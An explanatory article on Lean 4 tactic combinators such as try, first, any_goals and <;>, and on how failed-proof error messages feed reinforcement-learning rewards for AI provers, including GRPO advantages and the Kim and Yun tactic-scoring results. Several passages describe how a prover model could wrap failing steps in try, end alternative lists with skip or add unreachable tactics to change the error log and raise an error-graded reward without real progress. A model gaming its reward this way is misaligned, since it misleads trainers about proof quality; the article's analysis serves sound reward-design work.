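# Tactics That Hide Failure in Proof Assistants, and Rewards Based on Error Messages

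## How does a failed proof become a reward?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used examples. Lean has become the usual choice for work with artificial intelligence (AI). *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover among the AI provers that rely on Lean 4, the current version of Lean.

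Developers train many of these provers by trial and error. A language model writes a candidate proof, Lean checks it, and a training program converts the result into a number called the reward. Training then makes high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. A correct proof earns the full reward. When a proof fails, Lean returns error messages, and some training programs use them to rank failures. But Lean also has commands that catch the failure of other commands. A proof that uses them can fail with one general message where the same proof without them would have produced several specific ones. Whether this matters for training depends on how Lean reports failure and how the training program uses the report to calculate the reward.

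### From a theorem to a checked proof

The official Lean textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, introduces proofs with a very small theorem. Take two propositions p and q, a proof `hp` of p, and a proof `hq` of q. Then "p and (q and p)" holds:

```lean
theorem test (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The word `by` opens a block of tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms goals, and a goal is a statement still to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. Lean prints a goal's assumptions first, then the sign ⊢, then the statement. This block starts from the goal `⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p`. The rule `And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B, so applying it replaces the goal with two, `p` and `q ∧ p`. The line `exact hp` closes the first by supplying its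 proof, `hp`. The second `apply And.intro` splits `q ∧ p`, and the last two lines close the remaining goals. Every tactic either fails with an error or turns a goal into zero or more new goals.

All of this happens during elaboration, Lean's translation of the written proof into a full formal one. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean first parses the text, then elaborates it into a much simpler core language, and then passes the result to the kernel, a small program that checks it against the rules of the logic. The tactics above build a formal proof that Lean prints as `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the proofs in the required order. The kernel checks only this formal proof, not the tactics that built it. Other programmers have written independent versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, so that each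 can be checked against the others.

Elaboration also produces two records. The message log collects Lean's output, and each entry has a position in the source text and a severity of information, warning or error. The info trees store details for interactive use, including the goals at each point of a proof.

Lean's kernel guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, but the description of a failed proof comes mostly from the elaborator and the tactics, which have no such guarantee. According to the manual's chapter on tactics, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof, because the kernel checks every proof. Such a bug can't cause an incorrect proof to be rewarded when the reward depends only on acceptance, but it can make the score wrong when the reward depends on the messages.

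### Specific errors and unsolved goals

Suppose a model attempts the theorem with only two tactics, `apply And.intro` and then `exact hq`. The first goal is now `p`, and `hq` proves q, so the second tactic fails. Lean attaches an error to that line:

```
type mismatch
  hq
has type
  q : Prop
but is expected to have type
  p : Prop
```

Now suppose the model writes `apply And.intro`, then the correct `exact hp`, and stops. No tactic has failed, but the block ends with a goal left over. Lean attaches the error to the word `by`:

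```
unsolved goals
case right
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The type mismatch names the faulty step and the fault. The unsolved-goals error lists what remains and blames no step at all.

More powerful tactics have their own specific errors. The tactic `linarith`, from Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, proves inequalities by assuming the opposite of the goal and looking for a contradiction among the linear inequalities it has. If it finds none, it fails and prints the goal where it stopped. In a thread about the older Lean 3 in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021), a user had defined a relation `r` to mean "less than" and could not see why `linarith` failed on it. The message "linarith failed to find a contradiction" came with an assumption still written as `r y 0`, not as a "less than" inequality. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, identified the cause from the message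 and suggested unfolding the definition first, which worked.

An unsolved-goals error is harder to interpret, because the same type of error can follow a nearly complete proof or one that has not begun. *Functional Programming in Lean*, another official Lean book, shows both in one proof by induction. The tactic `skip`, which does nothing, leaves an unsolved-goals error. The simplifying tactic `simp`, used alone, fails with the error "`simp` made no progress". Once `simp` is given the right definition, it works, and the error changes back to unsolved goals. The remaining goal is now identical to an existing assumption, so one more tactic finishes the proof.

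The log also doesn't list everything that is wrong with an attempt. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* recommends it for sketching a proof before filling in the details, and Lean normally issues a warning wherever it appears. When elaboration fails on part of a proof, Lean can also log the error, insert a placeholder of its own, called a synthetic sorry, and continue. Lean's documentation page *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* notes that these insertions tend to suppress further errors, and that they don't trigger the usual warning because an error is already in the log. In the two-tactic attempt above, Lean reports the type mismatch but not the goal `q ∧ p`, which the attempt never touched.

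### What the training program receives

A training program can run Lean through a read-eval-print loop, or REPL, which accepts Lean text and returns a structured reply. The public REPL for Lean 4 returns a list of messages, each with a severity, a start and end position by line and column, and text. One sample reply in its documentation contains a type mismatch on line 1, between columns 23 and 26. The reply also lists every `sorry` the user wrote, with the goal it leaves unproved, and a proof that contains one produces the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'".

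The REPL can record each tactic with its position and the goals before it ran. It also has an experimental mode that runs tactics one at a time and returns the goals that remain after each. In the documentation's example, `apply Int.natAbs` changes the goal from a natural number to an integer, and `exact -37` then returns an empty list because no goals remain. This mode cannot yet replace the original `sorry` with the finished tactics, so checking a whole proof still requires running the complete text.

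The simplest reward is 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 otherwise, which discards nearly all of this. The program must still check more than error messages, since a proof consisting of `sorry` produces a warning but no error. Xin and colleagues point out that text that compiles may also add new axioms or prove an altered version of the theorem. Their checker therefore compares the candidate with the original statement and allows only three standard axioms.

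### The group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model produces an attempt, a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method doesn't require example answers, which suits theorem proving, where checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The algorithm does need a baseline to compare rewards against, because the same reward may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one.

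Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this purpose, takes its standard from the model's own attempts. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives attempt i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used this method with a binary reward and 32 candidate proofs per theorem. If one of the 32 succeeds, its advantage is about +5.6, and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18.

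If none succeeds, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) records the usual convention, which is to set every advantage in such a group to zero. The group then has no effect on what the model learns from reward. With binary rewards the size of the update has an exact expression, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives: if k of the G attempts succeed, the update is proportional to

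$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

For a group of 32 attempts, this coefficient is 0.5 when half succeed and about 0.17 when only one does. It is zero when all fail or all succeed.

Groups of this kind are common on hard problems. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. If the model proves a theorem once in a hundred tries on average, a group of 32 attempts will fail entirely about 72% of the time. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted such groups in a training run where the model attempted school-level word problems, rather than Lean proofs, in groups of four. Of 800 groups, 55% failed entirely and another 14.5% succeeded entirely, so more than two thirds contributed nothing.

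Some remedies don't use error messages. Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that their model could already solve some of the time, which excluded the hardest ones. Nie and colleagues found that doubling the group size from four to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. They also replaced the group mean with a fixed standard, +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, and reached 73.8% with groups of four. But a fixed standard gives every attempt in a failed group the same −1, whether it was one step short of a proof or nonsense.

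### Grading the failures

An error-graded reward is meant to separate those two cases. It scores failed proofs according to what Lean reported, so that a group with no successes can still produce nonzero advantages. The designer can grade by the number of errors, taking fewer messages as a sign of a better proof. The designer can also grade by the kind of error, for example by penalizing a type mismatch more than unsolved goals, on the view that every step at least ran in a proof that leaves goals unsolved. A third option is to grade by the position of the first error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) treats every tactic from the first reported error onward as wrong, and so rewards a long stretch of text before that error.

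Each of these schemes uses the message log to measure proof quality, but the log also changes for reasons unrelated to quality. The induction proof in the *Interlude* on tactics in *Functional Programming in Lean* is a harmless example. If the proof stops after `induction k`, Lean reports one unsolved-goals error listing two goals. If the proof instead names the two cases and uses `skip` in each, Lean reports two errors with one goal each. Both versions make the same mathematical progress, but a reward that penalizes each error would score the first version higher.

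The advantage formula can turn such a small difference into a large one. Suppose a group has four failed proofs, three with two errors and one with a single error, and the reward is minus the number of errors. The mean reward is −1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempt with one error gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A binary reward would give exactly the same advantages to one correct proof and three failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

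Variation in the number and kind of messages is a serious objection because the model can cause it. The model writes the text that Lean elaborates, and some of the commands available to it change what Lean reports. In the failed two-tactic attempt, the model could have written `try exact hq` instead of `exact hq`. The command `try` runs a tactic and succeeds even if that tactic fails. An unsolved-goals error at the word `by` would then replace the type mismatch in the log, although the attempt would be no closer to a proof. What does a model learn from an error-graded reward when it can influence which errors Lean reports?

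## What do try, first, any_goals and chained tactics do when a tactic fails?

Writing `try exact hq` instead of `exact hq` removes a type mismatch from Lean's log because `try` can succeed even when the tactic inside it fails. `try` is a combinator, a command that takes other tactics as arguments and controls how they run. People who write Lean by hand routinely use combinators that catch failures. These combinators differ in which failures they catch, what they undo and what they leave in the log.

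According to *The Tactic Language* in The Lean Language Reference, a tactic failure works much like an exception in an ordinary programming language. It passes outward until an enclosing command handles it. If none does, Lean logs an error and skips the rest of the block. Unlike most programming languages, Lean doesn't let the user catch only one kind of failure, so a `try` around a misspelt lemma name has the same effect as a `try` around a sensible step that didn't work.

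The design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. A tactic in LCF was a function in ML, a programming language they created for the system. It took a goal and returned a list of simpler goals, along with a function for turning proofs of those goals into a proof of the original. A tactic that didn't apply raised an exception. Functions called tacticals combined tactics into larger ones. THEN ran one tactic after another, ORELSE tried a second tactic if the first failed, and REPEAT ran a tactic until it failed. Failure was a normal part of searching for a proof, and catching the exception was safe because only the logic's rules could produce a theorem. HOL, Isabelle and Coq inherited the idea. *Tacticals*, a section of an old Coq manual, lists `Orelse`, `Repeat`, `Try` and `First`, and most of Lean's combinators have a counterpart there.

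### Combinators that catch failure

The basic combinator in Lean is `first`. It takes a list of alternatives separated by vertical bars and runs them in order until one succeeds. If they all fail, `first` fails too. When an alternative fails, Lean restores the state from before that attempt and then tries the next one, so a half-finished attempt doesn't change the goals.

The word "succeeds" has a narrow meaning here, which confused the author of a question on the Lean community's chat server. Cha (2025), in *when does a branch in the first combinator change the goal?*, worked through examples like this one:

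```lean
example (a b : Prop) (hb : b) : a ∨ b := by
  first | apply Or.inl | exact Or.inr hb
```

The statement is "a or b", and `hb` is a proof of `b`. The first alternative, `apply Or.inl`, chooses the left-hand side of the "or" and changes the goal to `a`, which can't be proved here. Because `apply Or.inl` throws no error, `first` stops there and never runs the second alternative, which is a complete proof. The attempt ends with an unsolved-goals error. Jovan Gerbscheid explained in the thread that this error comes from Lean's check at the end of the block, not from `apply`.

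Lean defines `try t` as `first | t | skip`, where `skip` does nothing and always succeeds. If `t` fails, Lean restores the goals and runs `skip`, so the failure adds nothing to the log. If `t` is a sequence of tactics, the whole sequence counts as one attempt. If `b` fails in `try (a; b)`, Lean also undoes the work of `a`, whereas `try a` followed by `try b` on the next line would keep it.

The combinator `repeat` runs a tactic until it fails. The Lean reference illustrates this with a home-made version called `rep`, which expands `rep t` into `first | t; rep t | skip`. Each round runs `t` and starts another round, and when `t` fails, `skip` ends the loop. Every ordinary use of `repeat` ends with a failure that Lean discards, even in correct proofs, so a caught failure is poor evidence that anything went wrong.

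When several goals are open, `any_goals t` runs `t` on each of them. It keeps the results where `t` succeeds and leaves the other goals unchanged. The reference describes it as `all_goals try t`, except that it fails if `t` fails on every goal. The error is then "failed on all goals", which replaces the specific message `t` would have given on each goal.

Lean doesn't let ordinary combinators catch errors about its own resource limits, so `repeat` can still fail with one. In another thread, *using repeat and all_goals to prove theorems*, Cha (2025) reported that `repeat` around an `all_goals` command ended with "maximum recursion depth has been reached" on a theorem that the tactics inside could prove. `all_goals t` succeeds when no goals are left, because there is no goal on which `t` could fail, so the loop continued after the proof was finished until it reached Lean's limit on nested calls.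 Replacing `all_goals` with `any_goals` fixed the problem, because `any_goals` fails when there are no goals and so stops the loop.

### Combinators that pass failure on

`all_goals t` also runs `t` on every open goal, but the whole command fails if `t` fails on any of them. The chain `t1 <;> t2` runs `t1` on the current goal and then `t2` on every goal that `t1` produced, and it fails if `t2` fails on any of them. A plain semicolon has the same meaning in Coq's old manual, but in Lean it only separates one tactic from the next.

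The focusing bullet, written `·`, selects the current goal, hides the others and runs the tactics indented under it. These tactics must close the goal. If they don't, Lean reports unsolved goals at the bullet. The Lean Language Reference recommends bullets whenever a tactic creates more than one new goal, because they show which steps belong to which goal.

Bullets also affect how many errors Lean can report from one run. Take a proof of "p and q" from an assumption `hr` that proves neither:

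```lean
example (p q r : Prop) (hr : r) : p ∧ q := by
  constructor
  · exact hr
  · exact hr
```

`constructor` splits the goal into `p` and `q`. Both bullets fail, and Lean logs a type mismatch for each. Without the bullets, the first `exact hr` ends the block and Lean logs one mismatch. If `constructor <;> try exact hr` replaces the last three lines, Lean logs no mismatch, only an unsolved-goals error listing `p` and `q`, even though all three attempts have the same mathematical content.

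### The recover flag

The bulleted version produces two errors because Lean logs the first, closes the goal with a synthetic sorry and continues. Lean's documentation calls this error recovery. Without it, the first failing bullet would throw an exception and Lean would never reach the second. Error recovery helps a person fixing a long proof see all the broken cases at once.

The same behaviour would cause a mistake inside `first`. If an alternative contained a failing bullet, and Lean logged the error and filled the gap with a placeholder, the alternative would appear to have succeeded and `first` would stop without trying the others. Lean therefore runs tactics with a flag called `recover`, which the Lean documentation says enables recovery in some tactics. For example, `cases`, which splits a goal into cases, fills in the unsolved ones with placeholders only when the flag is on. The function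 `withoutRecover` turns the flag off while a given tactic runs, and the documentation names `first` as a place where this is useful.

`first` runs every alternative except the last with recovery off. The last one keeps the surrounding recovery setting because no alternative follows it. In `try t` the last alternative is `skip`, so `t` itself always runs without recovery. If `t` contains three failing bullets, Lean stops at the first, throws an exception, catches it and restores the old state without attempting the other two.

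The behaviour of `all_goals` also depends on the recovery flag. The reference specifies only that `all_goals t` fails as a whole when `t` fails on any goal, not how many errors Lean logs. In Lean's implementation, when the flag is on, Lean runs `t` on every goal and logs an error for each failure before the whole command fails. When the flag is off, Lean throws the first failure immediately and doesn't try the remaining goals. The chain `t1 <;> t2` behaves the same way because Lean implements it through `all_goals`. In the example above, `constructor <;> exact hr` logs two mismatches at the top level of a proof but throws only one exception inside a `try`.

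The table collects these rules.

| Command | Can it succeed after a tactic inside it fails? | Goals after the failure | What Lean logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try t` | Yes | As they were before `t` | Nothing |
| `first` | Yes, if a later alternative succeeds | Restored before each new alternative | The last alternative's error, if all fail |
| `repeat t` | Yes | As they were before the failed round | Nothing |
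| `any_goals t` | Yes, if `t` succeeds on at least one goal | Goals where `t` failed stay unchanged | "failed on all goals", if `t` succeeds on none |
| `all_goals t` | No | The command fails as a whole | Recovery on: one error per failed goal. Recovery off: the first failure passes outward |
| `t1 <;> t2` | No | The command fails as a whole | The error from `t1`, or errors from `t2` as for `all_goals` |
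| `· t` | No | Recovery on: a placeholder closes the goal and Lean continues. Recovery off: the failure passes outward | The error from `t`, or unsolved goals if `t` stops early |

Four of the seven commands catch failure: `try`, `first`, `repeat` and `any_goals`. The list can't be complete, because any Lean programmer can define a new combinator, and the reference doesn't strictly separate combinators from other tactics. Lean's developers also keep adding combinators. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0 (2026-06-13)* (2026) mentions `first_par` and `attempt_all_par`, which run their alternatives in parallel.

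### An attempt to show every error

Losing the error messages is a nuisance for human users too. In March 2024 Massot (2024), in *Tactic combinator showing all errors*, asked other Lean users about an example that no tactic can prove, the claim that any two natural numbers are equal:

```lean
example (x y : Nat) : x = y := by
  first | rfl | aesop
```

The tactic `rfl` proves equations whose two sides are the same, and `aesop` is a general search tactic. When Lean tries `rfl` and then `aesop` and both fail, it prints only the error from `aesop`. With the order reversed, it prints only the error from `rfl`. Massot, a mathematician, wanted a combinator that would show both errors, clearly marked as a list of failed attempts, but none existed.

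The first suggestion, from Jireh Loreaux, was to copy `first` and log errors instead of throwing them. Loreaux withdrew it within minutes because the errors should appear only if every alternative fails. If the third alternative succeeds, for example, the errors from the first two should not appear.

Kyle Miller then wrote a replacement called `first'`. It runs an alternative with recovery off and, if that fails, runs the rest of the list. If the rest also fails, it logs the earlier error and rethrows the later one. This worked on Massot's example, and Miller suggested that the standard `first` could behave this way. Eric Wieser wrote a shorter version, then noticed that it broke with more than two alternatives. Thomas Murrills found that Miller's original had the same fault and worked out why.

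Suppose three alternatives, A, B and C, all fail. The combinator handles them as "A, or else (B, or else C)". The inner part logs B's error and throws C's. The outer part catches that exception, which restores the state from before the inner part began. In Lean this state includes the message log, so B's error disappears. The outer part then logs A's error and rethrows C's. Nothing else catches it, so the user sees the errors from A and C but not from B.

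Lean can report an error by throwing an exception, which interrupts the proof and can be caught, or by logging it, which adds an entry to a list. Ordinary catching in Lean is "backtracking", meaning that it undoes everything the failed tactic did, including logging any errors. A comment in the Lean documentation warns that the catch rolls back error messages and that this is bad when the same exception is thrown again. Lean also has a version of catch that doesn't backtrack, but a combinator that used it would have to restore the goals another way.

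Murrills got around the problem by packing several errors into a single exception, with each layer adding its own. For three alternatives, the log contained four entries: one for each failed tactic and another, headed "All failures", that repeated all three. Murrills called the code "extremely cursed" and offered it for fun. Miller thought that Lean needed a separate interactive mode in which tactics would report even the errors that an enclosing command catches, and judged the `recover` flag to be a different concept. Damiano Testa used no new code, but added `sorry` as a last alternative so that one of Mathlib's linters, programs that check style, would report that `rfl` and `aesop` had done nothing. This identifies the failed tactics but does not recover their messages.

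The thread implies that a training program can't recover the errors `first` catches by parsing the log better, because Lean deletes them before the log reaches the REPL. To get them, the program has to run the alternatives again, separately.

The last alternative also determines what Lean reports if all the earlier ones fail. A model can therefore influence the report by ending its list with `skip` or with a tactic whose error is mild. Human authors do the same when they order alternatives from fastest to slowest, though without thinking about the error message.

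### Tactics that never run

A chain can keep errors out of the log without catching any. In `simp <;> linarith`, Lean runs `linarith` on each goal that `simp` leaves. If `simp` closes the goal, none are left, and according to the reference, Lean doesn't run `linarith` at all. The second tactic is then unreachable, so it can't fail and can contain nearly anything that parses. Even a lemma name that doesn't exist would cause no error there, because Lean looks up names only when it runs the tactic that mentions them.

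Tactics on separate lines behave differently, because most tactics fail when no goal is left. In the thread about `all_goals`, Cha gave a minimal example that uses `assumption` twice, where the first use closes the only goal. Lean reports an error on the second use because there are no goals to be solved. The chain `assumption <;> assumption` would pass, and so would `assumption` followed by `all_goals assumption`, since `all_goals` succeeds when no goals remain.

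A question from December 2024 on the Lean community's chat server shows both behaviours in one line. The goal was to prove 1/x + 1 = (x + 1)/x for positive x. The tactic `field_simp` clears denominators, and `ring` proves equations that follow from the laws of arithmetic. The user asking the question had found that `field_simp; ring` proved the statement and expected `ring <;> (field_simp; ring)` to work too. The first `ring` rearranged the goal without closing it, so `(field_simp; ring)` ran. Another user who tested the line reported that `field_simp` then closed the goal by itself, and the final `ring`, which followed a plain semicolon, failed because no goal was left.

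Longer chains can contain tactics that can never run. Lean reads `simp <;> linarith <;> ring` as `(simp <;> linarith) <;> ring`. The tactic `linarith` either closes a goal or fails. If it closes every goal that `simp` left, `ring` has nothing to run on, and if it fails on one of them, the whole chain fails before `ring` runs. Changing the middle to `(try linarith)` makes `ring` reachable, because `try` lets an unsolved goal through. Without the parentheses, Lean takes all of `linarith <;> ring` as the argument of `try`, and `ring` still never runs.

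Deleting an unreachable tail never changes whether Lean accepts the proof. But the tail affects measures based on the text, such as the number of tactics or the share of the text before the first error, because a tactic that never runs produces no error.

### Automation that is quiet by itself

A proof can end in a single unsolved-goals error even without a combinator, because many automatic tactics can leave a goal unsolved without failing. Some automatic tactics fail unless they close the goal, some fail unless they change something, and some never fail.

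Tactics that either close the goal or fail are the strictest, and their results are the most informative for anyone reading the log. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*, `assumption` solves the goal from an existing assumption or fails, and `solve_by_elim`, which searches for a proof by repeatedly applying assumptions, "discharges the current goal or fails". Mathlib's `linarith` also either closes the goal or fails.

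Lean's simplifier `simp` follows the second contract. It succeeds if it changes the goal, even if the result is still far from proved, and otherwise fails with a "made no progress" error. So when `simp` simplifies a goal without closing it, Lean reports no error at that line. The error appears later, either when a stricter tactic fails on what remains or when the block ends and Lean reports unsolved goals.

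This contract depends on how Lean detects a change, and the check can pass when a tactic has done nothing. Version 4.31.0, released in June 2026, changed how Lean tracks goals internally. Before that, a goal could receive a new internal identifier merely because Lean had filled in some unknowns. According to the release notes, the change revealed many no-op uses of `dsimp`, a restricted form of `simp`. These had run in working proofs without changing the goals and could be deleted. Users can also turn off the progress check in `simp` with the `failIfUnchanged` option, which moves `simp` to the third contract.

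Mathlib's `ring` is meant to prove equations, but it can succeed without closing the goal. It first runs a strict version of itself and, if that fails, rearranges the goal into a standard form. This fallback counts as success if it changes the goal. Lean then prints a suggestion to use the rearranging tactic `ring_nf` directly, but as information rather than an error, so a reward based only on errors would miss it.

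The question about fractions includes a third attempt, `first | ring | (field_simp; ring)`. The second alternative was a working proof, but `ring` rearranged the goal, `first` treated this as success, and the attempt ended with unsolved goals. A change-or-fail tactic early in a `first` can thus block a correct proof later in the list. Writing `(ring; done)` instead turns `ring` into a close-or-fail tactic, because `done` fails if any goal remains. `first` then catches that failure and tries the next alternative.

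The search tactic `aesop` also accepts partial progress by default. If it can't finish, it leaves the goals it reached through its safe steps and issues a warning. It fails with an error only when it has made no progress, as in Massot's example. An option makes it fail unless it closes the goal. Mathlib's developers have used both forms. Brown CS1951x's *Lean 4 tactic index* (2023), a list of tactics for a university course, includes `aesop_cat`, a version for category theory that fails when it can't solve the goal, and `aesop_cat_nonterminal`, which doesn't and whose description recommends it only for exploration. Leaving half-simplified goals in a finished proof makes the proof fragile, because later changes to the automation can change which goals remain.

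Few of Lean's own tactics follow the never-fail contract without a `try` around them. `intros` is one of them. It moves the assumptions of an implication into the context and succeeds even if there are none. Rocq's `auto`, one of its most common tactics, also follows the contract. It searches for a proof using a database of hints, and it succeeds whether it solves the goal completely or leaves it unchanged. The current Rocq manual includes a sample macro, `reduce_and_try_to_solve`, that simplifies, introduces assumptions and then calls `auto`, and the macro still succeeds if `auto` finds nothing.

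A Rocq user who wants `auto` to fail when it doesn't finish the proof can write `solve [auto]`. *Tacticals* documents `Solve` as a combinator that fails with "Cannot solve the goal" unless one of its tactics finishes the proof. It documents `First` as reporting "No applicable tactic" when every alternative fails, so, unlike in Lean, even the last alternative's error is lost. The current Rocq manual describes the semantics of its tactic language as "often unclear". Rocq's command-line compiler stops at the first error in a file, so a failed file normally yields one error however many of its proofs are broken.

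Isabelle also has a tactic called `auto`, but it behaves differently. It combines simplification with logical search, works on all open goals at once, and leaves open whatever it can't prove. It fails if it changes nothing. Users can choose whether to accept partial progress: `apply auto` accepts it, while `by auto` ends the proof and fails if any goal remains. Isabelle also has short forms for the LCF combinators. A question mark after a method lets the proof continue if the method fails, a plus sign repeats the method, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

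You therefore can't reliably infer from a tactic's name what the absence of an error means. After `linarith`, it means that the goal is closed. After `simp`, it means that something changed, and after Rocq's `auto`, it guarantees neither.

Some ordinary Lean tactics also contain a hidden `try`. The most common is `rw`, which replaces one side of an equation with the other throughout the goal. In Lean's source code, which LeanSearch's *Init.Tactics* reproduces, `rw` consists of the plain tactic `rewrite` followed by `try (with_reducible rfl)`. After rewriting, Lean quickly checks whether the two sides of the goal have become identical, and ignores the result if they haven't. Similarly, `exists`, which supplies a value for a "there is" statement, ends with `try trivial`. A failed rewrite still produces an error, because Lean ignores failure only in the optional last step. A program that searches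 proofs for the word `try` would miss both of these uses, while a program that inspects the expanded form of each tactic would find a `try` in almost every proof that rewrites an equation.

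## How have training pipelines graded failed proofs, and did it help?

Developers of Lean provers usually don't grade failed proofs. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, the reward takes one value if Lean fully validates the proof and another if it doesn't, so a type mismatch, an unsolved goal and a timeout all receive the same reward. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues continued this practice in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026). They built models that predict Lean's response to a proof, including its error messages, without running Lean, but when they used these predictions to train a prover, they passed on only the verdict, valid or invalid.

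No published Lean prover appears to have learned from a reward that counts error messages or weighs them by kind. The closest attempts in Lean use the position of the first error, the number of goals left after each step, or the quality of accepted proofs, and their measured gains are small. The one large gain comes from a project outside Lean that counts failures by kind.

### Scoring tactics by the first error

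Kim and Yun split each attempt into its tactics and order them by where they start in the text. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects it, each tactic before the first error scores d₁ = −0.05, while the failing tactic and every tactic after it score d₂ = −0.10. A tactic counts as free of error if it doesn't appear in Lean's error log, so a `try` whose contents failed would count as free of error.

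These scores adjust the usual group-relative advantage. Let m be the share of attempts in the group that Lean accepted, A_i the ordinary advantage of attempt i, and φ_ij the score of its j-th tactic. A token is the small unit of text that a language model writes at each step. The advantage of token t, which lies in tactic j, is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \mathbf{1}[t \text{ is the first token of tactic } j]\,(\varphi_{ij} - m).$$

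Only the first token gets the extra term because it usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, and so determines what kind of step follows.

Suppose Lean accepts one attempt out of four. Then m is 0.25, and the ordinary advantage is +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The first token of each tactic in the accepted proof gets a further +0.75. In the failed proofs, the extra term is −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from the error onward. The totals are therefore −0.88 before the error and −0.93 from the error onward, a very small difference.

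A tactic's position relative to the error matters more when all four attempts fail. The ordinary advantage is then zero, so only the tactic scores remain: −0.05 before the error and −0.10 after it. Training therefore discourages tactics before the error half as strongly as those after it, but it still discourages every tactic in every failed proof, however good the tactic is.

Timeouts are an odd exception. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds and give a timed-out attempt a score of zero for both the outcome and the tactics. In a group with no successes, a timed-out attempt therefore receives no penalty, while an attempt with one mistake on its last line is penalized slightly at every step.

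### Gains and their spread

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 problems drawn at random from STP, a collection of 3.26 million Lean proofs. They sampled four attempts per problem and checked them with Lean 4.9.0-rc1. Training took less than a day on four graphics processors. They started from two seven-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had first fine-tuned on 500,000 STP examples. Both models write Lean code without reasoning in English first.

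The tests were MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises). A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 sampled proofs passes. The table gives the percentage solved, with the standard deviation Kim and Yun report.

| Starting model and test | Samples | Before training | Binary reward | Binary reward plus tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
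| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
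| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 ± 0.0 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The tactic scores beat the binary reward in seven of the eight rows and tie in the other. The consistency is encouraging, but the margins are narrow. In the best-known comparison, 59.2% against 57.9%, the gap is 1.3 points, or about three of MiniF2F's 244 test problems. If the two spreads are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so 1.3 points is a little under two standard deviations. No other row does clearly better. The eight rows also come from only two starting models, so they aren't separate experiments.

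The reported spread may also understate the uncertainty. Kim and Yun evaluated the final checkpoint of each run, so the spread probably reflects random variation in sampling proofs from one trained model. Training the same model twice could produce a larger difference.

### How much of the gain comes from the error log?

Kim and Yun also trained variants of STP-Lean with parts of the method removed. The variant that best tests whether error messages help sets both d₁ and d₂ to −0.10. Every tactic in a failed proof then gets the same score wherever the error is, so the error log no longer affects training. This variant still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F with 64 samples. With 32 samples it solved 57.7%, compared with 57.1% for the full method.

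On MiniF2F, then, most of the improvement over the binary reward doesn't depend on where Lean reported the error. It may come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, or from the small penalties that groups with no successes now receive. The position of the error seems to matter more on ProofNet. With equal penalties, the score was 17.6% at 32 samples and 18.1% at 64, each about one point (roughly two of the 186 problems) below the full method.

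Another variant instead made the gap between the scores for tactics before and after the error nine times as large, with d₁ at −0.05 and d₂ at −0.50. At 64 samples, the MiniF2F result stayed at 59.2%, and the ProofNet result fell slightly, to 18.6%. Kim and Yun describe the fixed tactic scores as "somewhat sensitive" to the choice of model and dataset.

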